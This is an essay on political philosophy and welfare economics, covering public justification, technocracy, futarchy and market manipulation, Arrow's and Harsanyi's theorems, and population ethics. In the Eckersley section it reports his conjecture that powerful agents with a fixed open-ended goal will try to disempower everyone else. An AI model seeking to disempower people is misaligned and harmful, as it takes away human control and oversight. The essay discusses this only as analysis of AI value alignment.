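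This also limits what a government may put into the u terms. Suppose a man would rather spend £1,000 on a religious pilgrimage than on medical care. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, the pilgrimage would do him more good. Nagel thinks this is a good reason for the man to spend his own money that way, but a poor reason for a public programme to pay for it, because people outside his religion can recognise the value of medicine but not of the pilgrimage. So a government may have to use a narrower measure of well-being than its citizens use for themselves, and perhaps a narrower one than the true measure. It is hard to say which goods everyone can recognise. A majority that likes opera may think it neutral to subsidise opera but partisan to subsidise pilgrimages.

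Nagel thinks a political decision can go beyond the existing consensus, which he treats only as a place to start, if the people who make it supply good reasons. On his view, a better moral theory would still be useful as a source of arguments to put to voters, but it wouldn't justify overruling them.

The political theorist Jon Elster defends a similar requirement in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*. Under his publicity condition, a government may not adopt a policy that works only if people don't know about it, except where voters themselves would want secrecy, as with a coming devaluation. For example, it may not invent useless jobs to give people self-respect, because the workers would lose that self-respect once they learned what the jobs were for.

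Elster applies the condition to the right to vote. Many countries once let only property owners vote, partly on the grounds that they were better educated and would make better decisions. Even if that had been true, a government couldn't coherently explain to poor people that they were incapable of understanding politics, because it would be asking them to understand a political argument. Someone who cared only about the quality of decisions would not object to excluding them. She could count the insult as a loss of well-being, but Elster points out that people feel insulted because they already think the exclusion is unjust.

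Elster also argues that governments depend on people's sense of justice even to find out what works. Suppose a government wants to know what would happen if workers owned and ran every firm, so it tries the idea in ten. The workers who volunteer may be unusually keen or reckless, and they may work harder because they are in an experiment. Banks may refuse to lend to ten odd firms, though they would have to lend if every firm were like that. The first few years' results may also reflect the upheaval rather than the new system. Elster concludes that a government often can't learn about a large reform without a large, long experiment, and that people will put up with one only if they think the reform is just. He thinks this is how universal suffrage and the welfare state came about.

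His forecasts suggest that he put too much faith in this idea. Writing in the 1980s, he thought that a guaranteed income and several other economic reforms had no chance because they lacked a simple argument from justice. He expected workers to gradually win control of their firms because they did have one. Forty years later, worker-run firms are still rare. People disagree about justice as well as efficiency.

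### Why efficiency needs a legislature

Bennett (2020), in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, argues that a government would need a legislature even if its only goal were efficiency, because there are several kinds of efficiency and they conflict. Gains from trade are greatest when many firms compete and prices are low, but economies of scale are often greatest when a few large firms do all the work.

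In Bennett's example, three large power plants can generate as much electricity as ten small ones and cost 20% less to run, but three firms aren't enough for competition to keep prices down. With invented numbers, suppose that small plants produce electricity for £10 a unit and sell it for £10, and that customers buy 100 units. Large plants produce it for £8 but charge more than £10, and customers buy five fewer units for every £1 on the price. Compared with small plants, the results are:

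| Price charged by large plants | Customers lose | Owners gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | £190 | £360 | +£170 |
| £16 | £510 | £560 | +£50 |
| £18 | £640 | £600 | −£40 |

The customers' loss includes what they pay on top of the old price and the benefit they miss on units they no longer buy. The Pareto test doesn't rank large and small plants at any of these prices, because switching in either direction makes somebody worse off. At £16, the owners could compensate the customers and still gain, but somebody would have to decide how to share the £50.

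A government can add up the gains and losses, but the result depends on whether the price will be £16 or £18. Bennett argues that people will disagree about such forecasts, and that even well-meaning people tend to overestimate the benefits of policies that help them. The owners will probably expect £16. A regulator could cap the price, though the firms might then cut costs in ways that harm customers.

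Bennett is arguing against classical liberals such as Ilya Somin, who want constitutions and judges to do more to protect markets from legislatures. He says that a constitution that spells out exactly what a government may do will go out of date when technology changes, as rules designed for railways did when cars arrived. If its wording is loose enough to adapt, judges will end up making political choices. Writing a social welfare function into a constitution would raise the same problem, because a fixed exponent of 1.3 couldn't be adjusted for new evidence, and officials who were free to change it would be making law.

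However, Bennett uses "legislature" to mean any continuing process that gives some people the power to change the rules, including oligarchy and autocracy. So he has shown that somebody must choose between the power plants, but a committee of economists could do it. He admits that he has barely discussed who should choose. His main reason for preferring elected bodies is that accountability to the population has been the most successful protection against arbitrary power.

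### What the designers leave out

Another reason for involving the public, according to Glen Weyl, is that they know things the experts don't. He is an economist who designs auctions and voting systems, so *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) is partly self-criticism. He defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts in formal methods, who turn a broad goal such as welfare into measurable targets and then optimise those. The public may judge the results, but can contribute to the design only through channels the experts provide, such as votes, bets and "likes".

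Weyl argues that every formal system leaves out something important, which its designers can't identify in advance. The gaps tend to reflect the narrow experience of the designers' own social class. If outsiders may judge only the results, nobody corrects the design until a disaster has happened. One of his examples is Brasília, which its architect designed to look impressive from above. The city was soon congested, yet its vast open spaces were empty, and most of the people forced to move there for government jobs feared or resented it. He also criticises the systems that economists design to match children to schools. Such a system can treat every applicant fairly, given the existing schools, while distracting a city from asking why some schools are so much worse than others.

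His best argument is that economists expect the public to make do with numbers but don't do so themselves. When they disagree with one another, they talk, write papers and hold seminars instead of counting likes, because they know how much a number leaves out.

Weyl therefore wants designers to care about fidelity and legibility as well as the best score. Fidelity is how much of the real world a system takes into account, and legibility is how easily outsiders can understand and criticise it. The two often conflict. A welfare function with terms for health, leisure and friendship has more fidelity than one that counts only income, but fewer people can follow it. McCarthy's student had some of the access Weyl wants, because the government published its assumptions. But the student had to write the challenge in a formal language, and it is hard to express in one the objection that a planned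 city won't feel like home.

In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that critics of technocracy keep citing the same failures. He counts mass vaccination and the American interstate highways among its successes, though experts also imposed these on a partly hostile public. He adds that the planners of Brasília didn't use the methods Weyl attacks. They never built a planned village and an ordinary one, compared the two, and copied the better one on a larger scale.

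Alexander's strongest point is that formal rules restrain people in power. Politicians who draw electoral districts by judgement can bend every boundary to help their own party. Someone who writes a short program to divide a state into compact shapes might still favour one party slightly, but can't adjust the bias district by district, and anyone can inspect the program. Elections restrain power similarly, because officials count votes instead of judging which side has the wiser supporters. Consultation can also favour whoever turns up. Alexander blames the housing shortage around San Francisco on planners who listen to local residents, because the residents usually want nothing built, and people who would move there if they could afford to aren't at the meetings.

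In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl denied that he was against formal mechanisms, and said that most people mean more by democracy than one person, one vote. He also objected to another of Alexander's examples, the desegregation of American schools. Alexander had presented it as the work of nine unelected judges, but Weyl pointed to the decades of activism that came before it. The example seems to support both of them, because activists forced the country to face an injustice that many people in power had ignored, and a court that didn't answer to local voters helped to overrule the majorities who defended it.

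Another reply, *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, doubts that legibility would achieve much by itself. Its author asks how an ordinary person is supposed to help fix a corrupt auction of radio frequencies, and suggests that voters may find it easier to judge a leader's charisma than his competence. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in open-source software, went unnoticed for years although anyone could have read the code. The author would pay people to look for flaws in a new institution, and would test it in field trials before using it widely. Weyl could accept all this, since people will find more flaws in a design they can understand.

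### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system called futarchy, which leaves the goals to voters and the rest to a mechanism. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy both combines people's values and gathers information, and that he wants to change only how it gathers information, because it does that badly.

In the short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they ignore people who know better, that we can tell afterwards whether a country has done well, and that betting markets are very good at gathering information. Applied to the visa policy that McCarthy's student challenged, with invented numbers, the system would work like this:

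1. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. They could start with national income and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment.
2. Someone proposes that the country admit tourists without visas.
3. Speculators trade an asset that will pay £1 for each point on the welfare measure in ten years' time. They trade it in two markets, one for the case in which the proposal becomes law and one for the case in which it doesn't.
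4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the proposal becomes law. Prices of £62 and £60 would mean that speculators expect it to raise welfare by 2 points.
5. The organisers cancel all the trades in the other market and return the money. After ten years, officials measure welfare and settle the remaining bets.

The prices would replace the model of consequences in the formula, so nobody would have to write down how visas affect good will. Hanson relies on an idea Hayek made famous, that market prices draw on knowledge scattered among many people. People who know nothing about visas have a reason to stay out of the market, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. Hanson notes that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, and that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard consistently beat the company's official forecasts of printer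 sales.

Such markets can mislead, however, because their prices reflect correlations as well as causes. Suppose that welfare next year will be 60 in normal times and 40 in a banking crisis, and that rescuing the banks would raise the 40 to 45. If speculators expect a rescue only in a crisis, they will rightly pay £45 for the asset in the market with a rescue and £60 in the market without one. An official who compared the prices would think that a rescue lowers welfare by 15 points, when in a crisis it would raise welfare by 5. The problem largely disappears if the government decides immediately and only by the prices, because speculators then learn nothing new about the banks from its decision. But officials often know things that speculators don't, and they can influence which proposals come up and when.

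Speculators can also make money by getting a bad policy adopted. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in some of these markets a fully informed trader can profit in this way even if she doesn't care which policy wins. Suppose she knows that policy A will lead to a score of 70 and policy B to 65, while their prices are £69 and £50. If she trades honestly, A wins and she earns very little, because its price was almost right. She could instead sell A until its price falls to £60 and buy B until its price rises to £65. The government then adopts B, the organisers cancel her trades in A, and she keeps her profit on the B assets she bought for as little as £50. Another trader who knew the truth about A could spoil her plan by buying it at £60, so the danger is greatest for policies that few people understand.

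One remedy is for the government to choose policies at random some of the time, so that traders can't count on the organisers cancelling a dishonest bet. But the government would then sometimes adopt a policy it expected to be worse, which would be hard to justify to the people who lost by it.

Commercial prediction markets have also had problems with insider trading and manipulation. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) reports that a White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 by betting on what the president would say. Such insiders can make prices more accurate, but other people may stop trading if they expect to lose to them. Some gamblers may also try to change the facts that settle their bets. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats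 to journalists. Under futarchy, the statisticians who measure national welfare would be obvious targets.

### Choosing the measure

The hardest problem for the division of labour Hanson proposes in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) is that people often discover what they value by looking at particular policies. Suppose the official measure counts income, health and leisure, and speculators expect it to rise if the government closes remote villages and moves their residents to cities. Many voters might then realise that they care about villages. Under Hanson's basic rule, the proposal becomes law unless their representatives change the measure in time. But if representatives change it whenever voters dislike a proposal, the country is in effect voting on policies again.

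Futarchy also does badly by Nagel's standard, because a price comes without reasons. The villagers would learn only that the asset was trading at £62 in one market and £60 in the other. With McCarthy's pseudo-proofs, they could at least have seen which assumptions to attack. Weyl would probably object too, since he lists bets among the narrow channels through which technocrats let the public contribute.

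The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz has proposed an alternative that needs no official measure. Hanson explains in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that speculators would predict whether people judging a decision in hindsight would approve of it. These judges could take the villages into account even if nobody had thought of them in advance. But somebody would have to choose the judges, and speculators would be predicting the judges' prejudices as well as their wisdom.

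Whoever writes the question also has a lot of power. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that in online organisations, a few people might decide which values go into a futarchy market, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the betting site Polymarket, argues that a precise percentage hides disputes over the rules and over whose beliefs count.

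### The trials so far

No country has adopted futarchy. The trials have mostly been in organisations that run on blockchains, whose members already vote online on how to spend shared funds. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a trial from 2025. Optimism, which supports a group of blockchain networks, wanted to give grants to the projects that would attract the most new deposits to those networks in 84 days. A betting market and Optimism's usual committee each chose five projects from the same list of 22. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, the market had 430 forecasters, who bet with play money.

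The market and the committee agreed on two projects. The market's other three attracted about $32.5 million more than the committee's other three, mainly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst. With only three projects on each side, luck could easily explain the difference. A commenter added that the committee had worked from little more than a list of names, and that picking projects at random would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its normal process.

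The forecasts were far too high. The five winners were supposed to attract about $239 million between them and attracted about $31 million. The errors were also unequal, which matters more, because a government using futarchy would only compare prices, and an error that raised them all equally would do no harm. The market's first choice was supposed to attract $59 million and attracted nothing, apparently in part because people misunderstood how the measure would count its deposits.

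Optimism blamed the play money, since forecasters lost nothing by exaggerating. But Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, says an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that they need real money. Optimism also mentions that the forecasts decided who got the grants, which may be a better explanation. Anyone who wanted a project to win had a reason to exaggerate its prospects, and real money wouldn't remove that reason if the grant was worth more than the bet.

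Other organisations have gone further, including at least a dozen teams on the Solana blockchain that have used decision markets run by MetaDAO, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. One of them, Sanctum, became the first Solana project to adopt the system fully, and its first market drew more than 200 trades in three hours. But the number of trades is weak evidence of whether the decisions were good, and the headline of Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* suggests that supporters are still waiting for proof.

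These trials don't test the political part of the proposal. Optimism had already chosen deposits as its goal, whereas a country's citizens would argue about what to measure. Governments may not get as far as a trial. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency tried to use prediction markets just to forecast events abroad, and the project ended soon after opponents in Congress objected to letting people bet on national security.

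### Turning votes into instructions

People who want to leave the goals to politics have to show that politics can produce them. Voters have little selfish reason to study the issues. If you have a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better party is worth £10,000 to you, your vote is worth a tenth of a penny to you on average. This also means that voters lose little by using their vote for the public good, but they may still be wrong about what the public good requires.

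Votes are also an unreliable guide to what people want. Someone whose favourite party can't win may vote for her second choice. Elster writes that, apart from dictatorship, the only voting method that never rewards this is a lottery in which an option with 10% of first choices has a 10% chance of winning. Hardly anyone would choose a government that way. Even honest votes don't always add up to a consistent ranking, as Arrow's theorem implies.

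Discussion can help, because people sometimes change their minds or drop demands that they can't defend in public. Elster thinks that when discussion among equals works, it is much better than other ways of making decisions, but that it may be worse when it fails, for example because participants start trading votes or a few confident people take over. He suspects that it works reliably only where people are economically far more equal than in any existing democracy.

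Even after a perfect vote, someone has to turn the result into instructions. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to cut poverty without harming growth. Officials still have to decide where to draw the poverty line and how much growth to give up if the two goals conflict. They also have to decide what to count. *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, discusses the work of the historian Theodore Porter, who regards that choice as intensely political. So even when the goals are left to politics, someone still has to formalise them, and the job often falls to unelected officials.

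One American administration, for example, recommended income weights and the next dropped them. If goals are a matter of decision, this is not a problem, because a newly elected government is entitled to change them. But hardly any voters can have had an opinion about the weights' exponent of 1.4, so it is a stretch to say that they decided it.

Legislators could take more of these decisions themselves if officials showed them what different weights would lead to before they voted. The French tax simulators already do something similar. A legislature could also set limits, such as a maximum level of inequality, and let officials look for the most efficient policy within them. This seems a better division of labour than futarchy, because legislators could see the policies before they committed to the goals. They would still disagree about the weights and would need some rule for combining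 their views.

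## Can people's interests be combined into one measure of social good?

Legislators who disagree about the weights need a rule for combining their views, and a government that computes the best policy needs a rule for combining its citizens' interests. Economists and philosophers have proved several theorems about such rules. People cite some of these theorems as proof that there is no such thing as the good of a whole society, and others as proof that it must be a sum of individual interests.

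### A vote that goes in a circle

Suppose three people rank three policies:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

As with the student's three universities, the ranking goes in a circle. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the group picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It gives a lot of power to whoever chairs the meeting. A chair who wants A can first hold a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then one between B and A, which A wins.

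Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting rules. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any rule at all could turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group without this sort of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
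- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* notes that the conditions other than the ban on a dictator look innocuous, but together they require one.

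Majority voting breaks the condition against cycles, and the Borda count breaks the last condition. In Gaertner's election with seven voters, x beat y under the Borda count only because of where the voters ranked the other two options. Without those two options, y would have won by four votes to three.

### Why somebody ends up as a dictator

The proof relies on the idea of a decisive group, which is one that the collective ranking follows whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else thinks. The whole population is decisive, because unanimous preferences prevail. Any decisive group of more than one person contains a smaller decisive group, so some single person must be decisive.

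The first step is to show that a group with power over one choice also has power over the others. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B even when everyone else prefers B. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let all the outsiders put B above both A and C. The collective ranking then puts A above B, because the group prefers A, and B above C, because everyone does. So it must put A above C. But the outsiders could have ranked A and C either way round, and only people's rankings of those two may affect the result. The group can therefore get A ranked above C whatever the outsiders prefer. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair.

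Now suppose that persons 1 and 2 are decisive together, and that everyone has the rankings in the table. Both of them prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. The question is where A goes:

- If A ranks above C, person 1 has got his way alone, because the others both prefer C to A. His power spreads, and he is a dictator.
- If A doesn't rank above C, it must rank below B. Only person 2 prefers B to A, so she has got her way alone, and she is the dictator.

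The same argument splits a decisive group of any size, including the whole population. So the three rankings that produce Condorcet's cycle under majority voting make every other rule fail too.

Some political scientists, following William Riker, have concluded that the "will of the people" is incoherent. Arrow was more cautious. He called his conditions value judgements and recognised that a good rule sometimes shouldn't meet all of them. For example, a rule doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings if some never occur. If A, B and C are low, medium and high tax rates, and everyone likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, nobody will rank the medium rate last. Then Person 3's ranking can't occur, and an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle.

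The economist Ian Little objected to the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. The condition links the group's ranking in one situation to its ranking in another where people's tastes have changed, and Little saw no reason for the new ranking to resemble the old one. His objection works well for someone judging one society at one moment, as Bergson and Samuelson did with their social welfare functions. It is less useful to a legislature that has to write a formula into law before it knows what citizens will want next year.

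### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Arrow also restricted what his rules could use. They take in rankings and nothing about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. He thought that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual way to escape his theorem is to deny this. Suppose we know how much good each policy would do each person, and the numbers fit the earlier rankings:

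| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 11 |

The totals rank B first, A second and C third, with no cycle. But if we multiply person 3's numbers by ten, to 50, 40 and 100, the totals become 60, 59 and 101. C now wins, although person 3's preferences haven't changed. So we need a reason to think that person 3's 10 stands for as much good as person 1's 10. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we measure how strong each person's preferences are but can't compare one person's scale with another's.

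Different rules for combining people's welfare require different comparisons between people. A utilitarian only has to know whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. Someone who uses leximin only has to know which of them is worse off, and a prioritarian has to know both. So anyone who says that welfare can't be compared should say which comparison is impossible.

The economist Lionel Robbins raised the best-known doubt in 1932. If Ann and Ben disagree about which of them enjoys £1,000 more, he argued, no test can settle it. A blood test, for example, would measure their blood and not their satisfaction. In 1938, he retold a story about a high-caste Brahmin who, on hearing Bentham's doctrine that everyone counts equally, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins didn't sympathise with the Brahmin, but he thought science couldn't refute him. He also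 thought that economists who assume people are equally capable of happiness are making an ethical assumption, though he didn't object as long as they admitted it.

One reply is that this doubt would also stop us from knowing that anyone is in pain. We can't observe Ben's pain, only that he is screaming and holding his burnt hand, yet nobody thinks it unscientific to believe he is in pain. From the same kind of evidence, we can tell that his burn hurts more than Ann's mosquito bite. Sen used the example of Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. Even if Nero enjoyed himself greatly, we can be confident that he gained less than the other Romans together lost.

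Harsanyi, another economist, replied that people get different amounts of happiness from the same thing because of factors such as their biology and upbringing. If two people were alike in all those respects, we would expect them to feel the same. On this view the Brahmin made a factual claim, and what we know about human nervous systems gives us no reason to believe it. However, nobody knows the causal laws well enough to say whether Ann enjoys tea 10% more than Ben does.

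Governments have started to make such comparisons anyway. Since 2021, British guidance has let officials value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 a year. Using the same value for everyone assumes that a move from 5 to 6 means as much for Ann as for Ben. That could easily be wrong for a particular pair of people, for example if Ben gives a 10 only when he is ecstatic and Ann gives one after any decent week. Such errors may largely cancel out when officials compare two large groups, unless one group tends to use the scale differently.

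I think Robbins was right that we can't compare people's happiness precisely, and that treating people as equally capable of happiness is partly an ethical decision. But we need only a rough comparison to judge many policies, and we can often make one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the most important theorem on the other side in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among uncertain prospects are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. We can therefore give every outcome a utility for each person, so that she prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility.
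2. The ranking for society is consistent in the same sense.
3. If everyone finds two prospects equally good, they are equally good for society.

It follows, with a suitable choice of zero, that social good is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Surprisingly, the premises lead to a sum even though they don't mention adding. An example with two people and two coin tosses shows why. Let W(10, 0) be the social value of an outcome that gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, and let W(0, 0) be 0.

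- In one toss, heads gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing, and tails gives Ben 10 and Ann nothing.
- In the other, heads gives them 10 each, and tails gives them nothing.

Each person gets 5 on average from either toss, so both are indifferent, and by premise 3 the tosses are equally good for society. By premise 2, society also judges a toss by the average of its outcomes. Therefore:

½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 10) = ½W(10, 10) + ½W(0, 0)

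So W(10, 10) equals W(10, 0) plus W(0, 10), which means the good of helping both people is the good of helping Ann plus the good of helping Ben. A similar argument shows that each person's contribution rises in a straight line. Ann finds a guaranteed 5 as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, and Ben gets nothing in either case, so W(5, 0) must be half of W(10, 0).

A prioritarian who adds the square roots of these numbers has to reject a premise. She scores a guaranteed 5 for Ann at about 2.2 and an even chance of 10 or 0 at about 1.6, so she thinks society should prefer the guarantee. That is uncomfortable, because Ann doesn't mind which she gets, and the prioritarian overrules her about a risk that affects nobody else.

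Others reject premise 2. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Ben need it equally. If it would be equally good to give it to either of them, premise 2 implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi could count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, so that losing a toss is better for Ben than never having a chance. But the theorem then rules out much less, because people who disagree about fairness can describe the outcomes to fit their own views.

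Even if we accept all three premises, we still don't know the weights. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, and another gives Ann 4 and Ben 5. With equal weights, the first policy wins by 10 to 9. If Ben's weight is more than 1.2 times Ann's, the second wins. Equal weights have no meaning until Ann's and Ben's utilities share a unit, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't avoid Robbins's problem. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it, but to answer that you would have to compare being Ann with being Ben.

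Sen raised the deeper objection that these utilities may not measure welfare. They only describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose that Ann's welfare could be 0, 25 or 100, and that she is so cautious that a guaranteed 25 is as good to her as an even chance of 0 or 100. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, we could give the three outcomes utilities of 0, 5 and 10, which are the square roots of her welfare. If Ben is equally cautious, adding their utilities means adding the square roots of their welfare, which is what a prioritarian wants to do. So the theorem can't show that we should maximise total welfare.

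Harsanyi's defenders can ask what it means to say that Ann's welfare is "really" 25 rather than 50, apart from which gambles she would accept. If it means nothing, her utilities are the only measure of her welfare we have. But many people think they can tell that one headache is about twice as bad as another without imagining any gambles, which gives them some reason to side with Sen.

### When policies change who exists

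Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever the government does. Parfit's repugnant conclusion, in which an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, shows what can happen to a sum when the number of people varies. Philosophers have since proved that it is hard to avoid this conclusion without accepting something else that looks just as bad. The computer scientist Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a simple theorem of this kind by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In plain terms, it has four conditions:

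- **Quality.** Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
- **Addition.** It doesn't make things worse to benefit everyone who exists and add more people whose lives are worth living.
- **Equality.** If you add enough poor lives to a group of excellent ones, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same life, slightly better than the poor ones.
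- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same life, which is better than any life in the other, then that population is better.

No ranking of populations meets all four. With invented numbers:

| Population | Number of people and well-being of each | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 million at 100 | |
| J | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | At least as good, by Addition |
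| K | 1,000 million at 2 | At least as good, by Equality |
| M | 1,000 million at 3 | Better, by Dominance |

So M is better than H. But a life at 3 is barely worth living, so by Quality H is at least as good as M. (If 999 million poor lives aren't enough for Equality to apply, we can use more.)

Every theory has to drop at least one condition. Someone who maximises total well-being drops Quality and accepts the repugnant conclusion. Someone who maximises the average drops Addition, because the average falls from 100 in H to 1.1 in J. Her view also implies that adding 100,000 people in agony, at −100, to H is better than adding a million people at 50, because the average falls to about 82 in the first case and to 75 in the second.

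Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, partly because nobody can picture billions of lives well enough to trust their intuitions about them. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that no plausible theory avoids it. Real policies add people to an existing population, whereas philosophers usually compare two populations in isolation. Suppose a million people are in agony at −100. Adding a thousand excellent lives at 100 raises the average only to −99.8, while adding a billion lives at 1 raises it to about 0.9. So the average view, which is supposed to avoid the repugnant conclusion, also sometimes favours adding a vast number of barely worthwhile lives over a smaller number of excellent ones.

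This shows that switching from the total to the average does not solve the problem. Still, adding a billion mediocre lives to a world in agony may be more reasonable than replacing a happy world with them, and many people will find only the replacement repugnant.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Eckersley concludes from theorems like Arrhenius's that a machine which makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single objective that ranks every outcome, and he would say the same of a rigidly rule-based bureaucracy. He thinks the problem remains even if the machine learns its objective from people instead of getting it from a programmer. People who compare H, J, K and M two at a time may have circular preferences, in which case a machine that has to produce one consistent ranking will contradict some of their answers.

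He suggests two alternatives and proves a limit on each. The machine could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the example, it would have to leave at least two comparisons open, because if it left open only H against M, the other three would still imply that M is better than H. Or the machine could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being broken.

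Eckersley's proofs don't establish his conclusion by themselves, because many rankings are free of cycles, including those by total and average wellbeing. He also needs the claim that none of these rankings is well enough supported to base decisions on. He argues for it on the grounds that philosophers are uncertain and the public is divided. That makes his case a version of "not yet", since a better argument for one of the rankings could defeat it. His case also matters less for some decisions than he suggests. He thinks the theorems apply to the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's health service uses to compare treatments, but a hospital choosing between two patients usually isn't deciding how many people will exist.

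A machine with gaps in its ranking must still act when it reaches one. Eckersley lists several options, such as waiting, asking a human or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. He also has a political reason for wanting a machine to be uncertain even about a good objective. He notes that totalitarian movements have often been certain that they were right, and conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with a fixed, open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower everyone else.

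### How much of this matters to a government

Budolfson and Spears think governments mostly won't face these puzzles. Climate change is one of their examples. Someone who maximises average wellbeing wants to cut emissions because warming makes people worse off. Someone who maximises total wellbeing shares that reason, and has an extra one if warming also reduces the number of people. But if the government is already cutting emissions as fast as politics allows, the extra reason doesn't change what it should do.

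Budolfson and Spears also argue that average and total well-being conflict less than textbooks suggest, because the average should include everyone who has ever lived. As an invented example, suppose 100 billion people lived in the past with an average well-being of 10. If 10 billion people live in the future at 50, the average over all time is about 13.6. If 20 billion live at 45, it is about 15.8. So someone who maximises the average should prefer the larger future population, even though its members are worse off than those of the smaller one. The argument assumes that future people will be better off than past people, which they think likely.

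For cases where the theories do disagree, they suggest giving each outcome a score of:

(ū − c) × n^α

Here n is the number of people and ū is their average wellbeing, which can be adjusted for inequality. c is how good a life must be before adding it counts as an improvement, and α sets how much population size matters. When c is 0, the formula gives average wellbeing if α is 0 and total wellbeing if α is 1. Officials could try a range of values for c and α and see whether the best policy changes. For example, if c is 0, 10 billion people with an average wellbeing of 45 are better than 8 billion with an average of 50 only when α is above about 0.47.

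This is sensible, and similar to how officials already test other disputed numbers. But I think Budolfson and Spears go too far when they say that uncertainty about population ethics isn't an important problem for policy. As they acknowledge, theories can agree on the best option and still disagree about how much better it is, which matters when setting a budget. Two ministers may both want to reduce a small risk of human extinction, but they are unlikely to agree on how much to spend if only one of them thinks that losing all future generations would be trillions of times worse than losing everyone alive today.

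### The Saturation View

MacAskill, one of the three philosophers who proposed averaging across moral theories, has tried to get round Arrhenius's theorem by changing what the measure counts. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of work with Christian Tarsney, starts from a different problem with existing theories. One imagined world contains many different excellent lives. In another, the same number of people all live exact copies of the best of those lives. Most of us would think the varied world is better. But raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person would improve it, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. Well-being in the improved world would be exactly the same as in the world of copies, so any theory based only on levels of well-being must rate those two worlds equally. Such a theory must therefore rate the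 world of copies above the original varied world.

MacAskill therefore proposes that similar lives or experiences add less and less value as their number grows. His toy model is a grid of nine squares, each standing for a type of experience. A good experience lights up its own square and the squares next to it. If a square receives x units of well-being, its brightness is:

x ÷ (x + 1)

One unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1. The value of a world is its total brightness, minus a similar total for suffering. Endless copies of one excellent experience can light at most six squares, so they are worth less than 6, while a varied world can get close to 9. Barely good experiences light only the central square, so no number of them can be worth more than 1.

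On this view, a large and varied population of excellent lives is better than any number of barely worthwhile ones, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. The argument from H to M fails at the step from J to K, because making everyone equal at a low level removes every type of experience that only excellent lives contain. MacAskill accepts conditions like Addition and Equality only where they leave the variety of the world unchanged. The view also puts an upper limit on value, which explains why a government shouldn't give up a very good outcome for a tiny chance of an astronomically better one.

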